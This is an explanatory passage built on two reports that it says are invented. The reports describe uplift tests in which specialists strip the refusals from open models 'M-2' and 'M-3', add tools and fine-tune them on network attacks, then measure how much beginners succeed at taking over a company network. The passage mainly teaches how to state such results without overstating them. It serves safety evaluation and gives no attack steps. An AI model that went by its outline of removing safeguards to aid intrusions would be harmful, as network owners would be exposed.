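Both reports below are invented and use the M-2 protocol, with the best current open model added to the baseline. The bold sentence in each is the one authors most often overstate. The first test found no harmful uplift.

> We tested the claim that an uncensored copy of M-2 raises beginners' success rate at taking over a small company's network by less than 15 percentage points. The testers used the exact files that the developer plans to publish. Specialists spent $1 million and 2,400 hours removing the model's refusals, building tools for it and training it further on network attacks, but did not try combining it with other models. Each participant had four weeks and $10,000. Of 200 beginners with M-2, 66 succeeded (33 per cent), compared with 62 of 200 (31 per cent) who had web search and the best open model of January 2027. The difference is 2 points, with a 95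 per cent range from −7 to 11, which supports the claim for beginners with this budget on this task. M-2 refused 3 of 1,000 sampled requests, and in a separate exercise the specialists found nine of ten planted abilities. The developer paid for the computing, and the referee controlled the data and publication. The referee holds the training data and settings in a private annex. Testing ended on 1 March 2027. The result expires on 1 July 2028, or earlier if a new method adds more than 3 points to a comparable model's score.

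"M-2 does not help attackers" would overstate the result. The data are consistent with up to 11 points of help, and the test covered only beginners and one kind of attack. "M-2 is safe to release" would overstate it further, because that claim also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much benefit the release would bring.

The second test used another invented model, M-3, and found a large effect.

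> The claim was that an uncensored copy of M-3 raises beginners' success rate on the same task by 15 points or more. Specialists used $40,000 and 300 hours to remove refusals from the planned release files and add tools. They did not try further training. Of 200 beginners with M-3, 118 succeeded (59 per cent), compared with 62 of 200 (31 per cent) with web search and the best open model of January 2027. The difference is 28 points, with a 95 per cent range from 19 to 37. M-3 refused 5 of 1,000 sampled requests. A second team prepared its own copy from a general description, tested 100 people per group, and found a difference of 25 points, with a range from 12 to 38. The copied network had no staff watching for intruders, a limitation the supporter had accepted in writing beforehand. **An uncensored copy of M-3 raises the success rate of beginners with this budget by at least 15 points on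 this task.** The critic's organization paid a quarter of the costs. The testers have told the software's makers about the flaws that participants used and are withholding the attack steps. Testing ended on 1 March 2027. The comparison needs repeating when a stronger open model becomes available.

With M-3, 59 per cent of the beginners succeeded, compared with 31 per cent without it. Quoting the 59 per cent alone would credit M-3 with all of those successes, although about half of them would probably have happened anyway. The results also don't support the claim that M-3 "lets anyone hack a company", which a press release would probably make, because 41 per cent of the beginners failed even with M-3 and nobody was defending the network.
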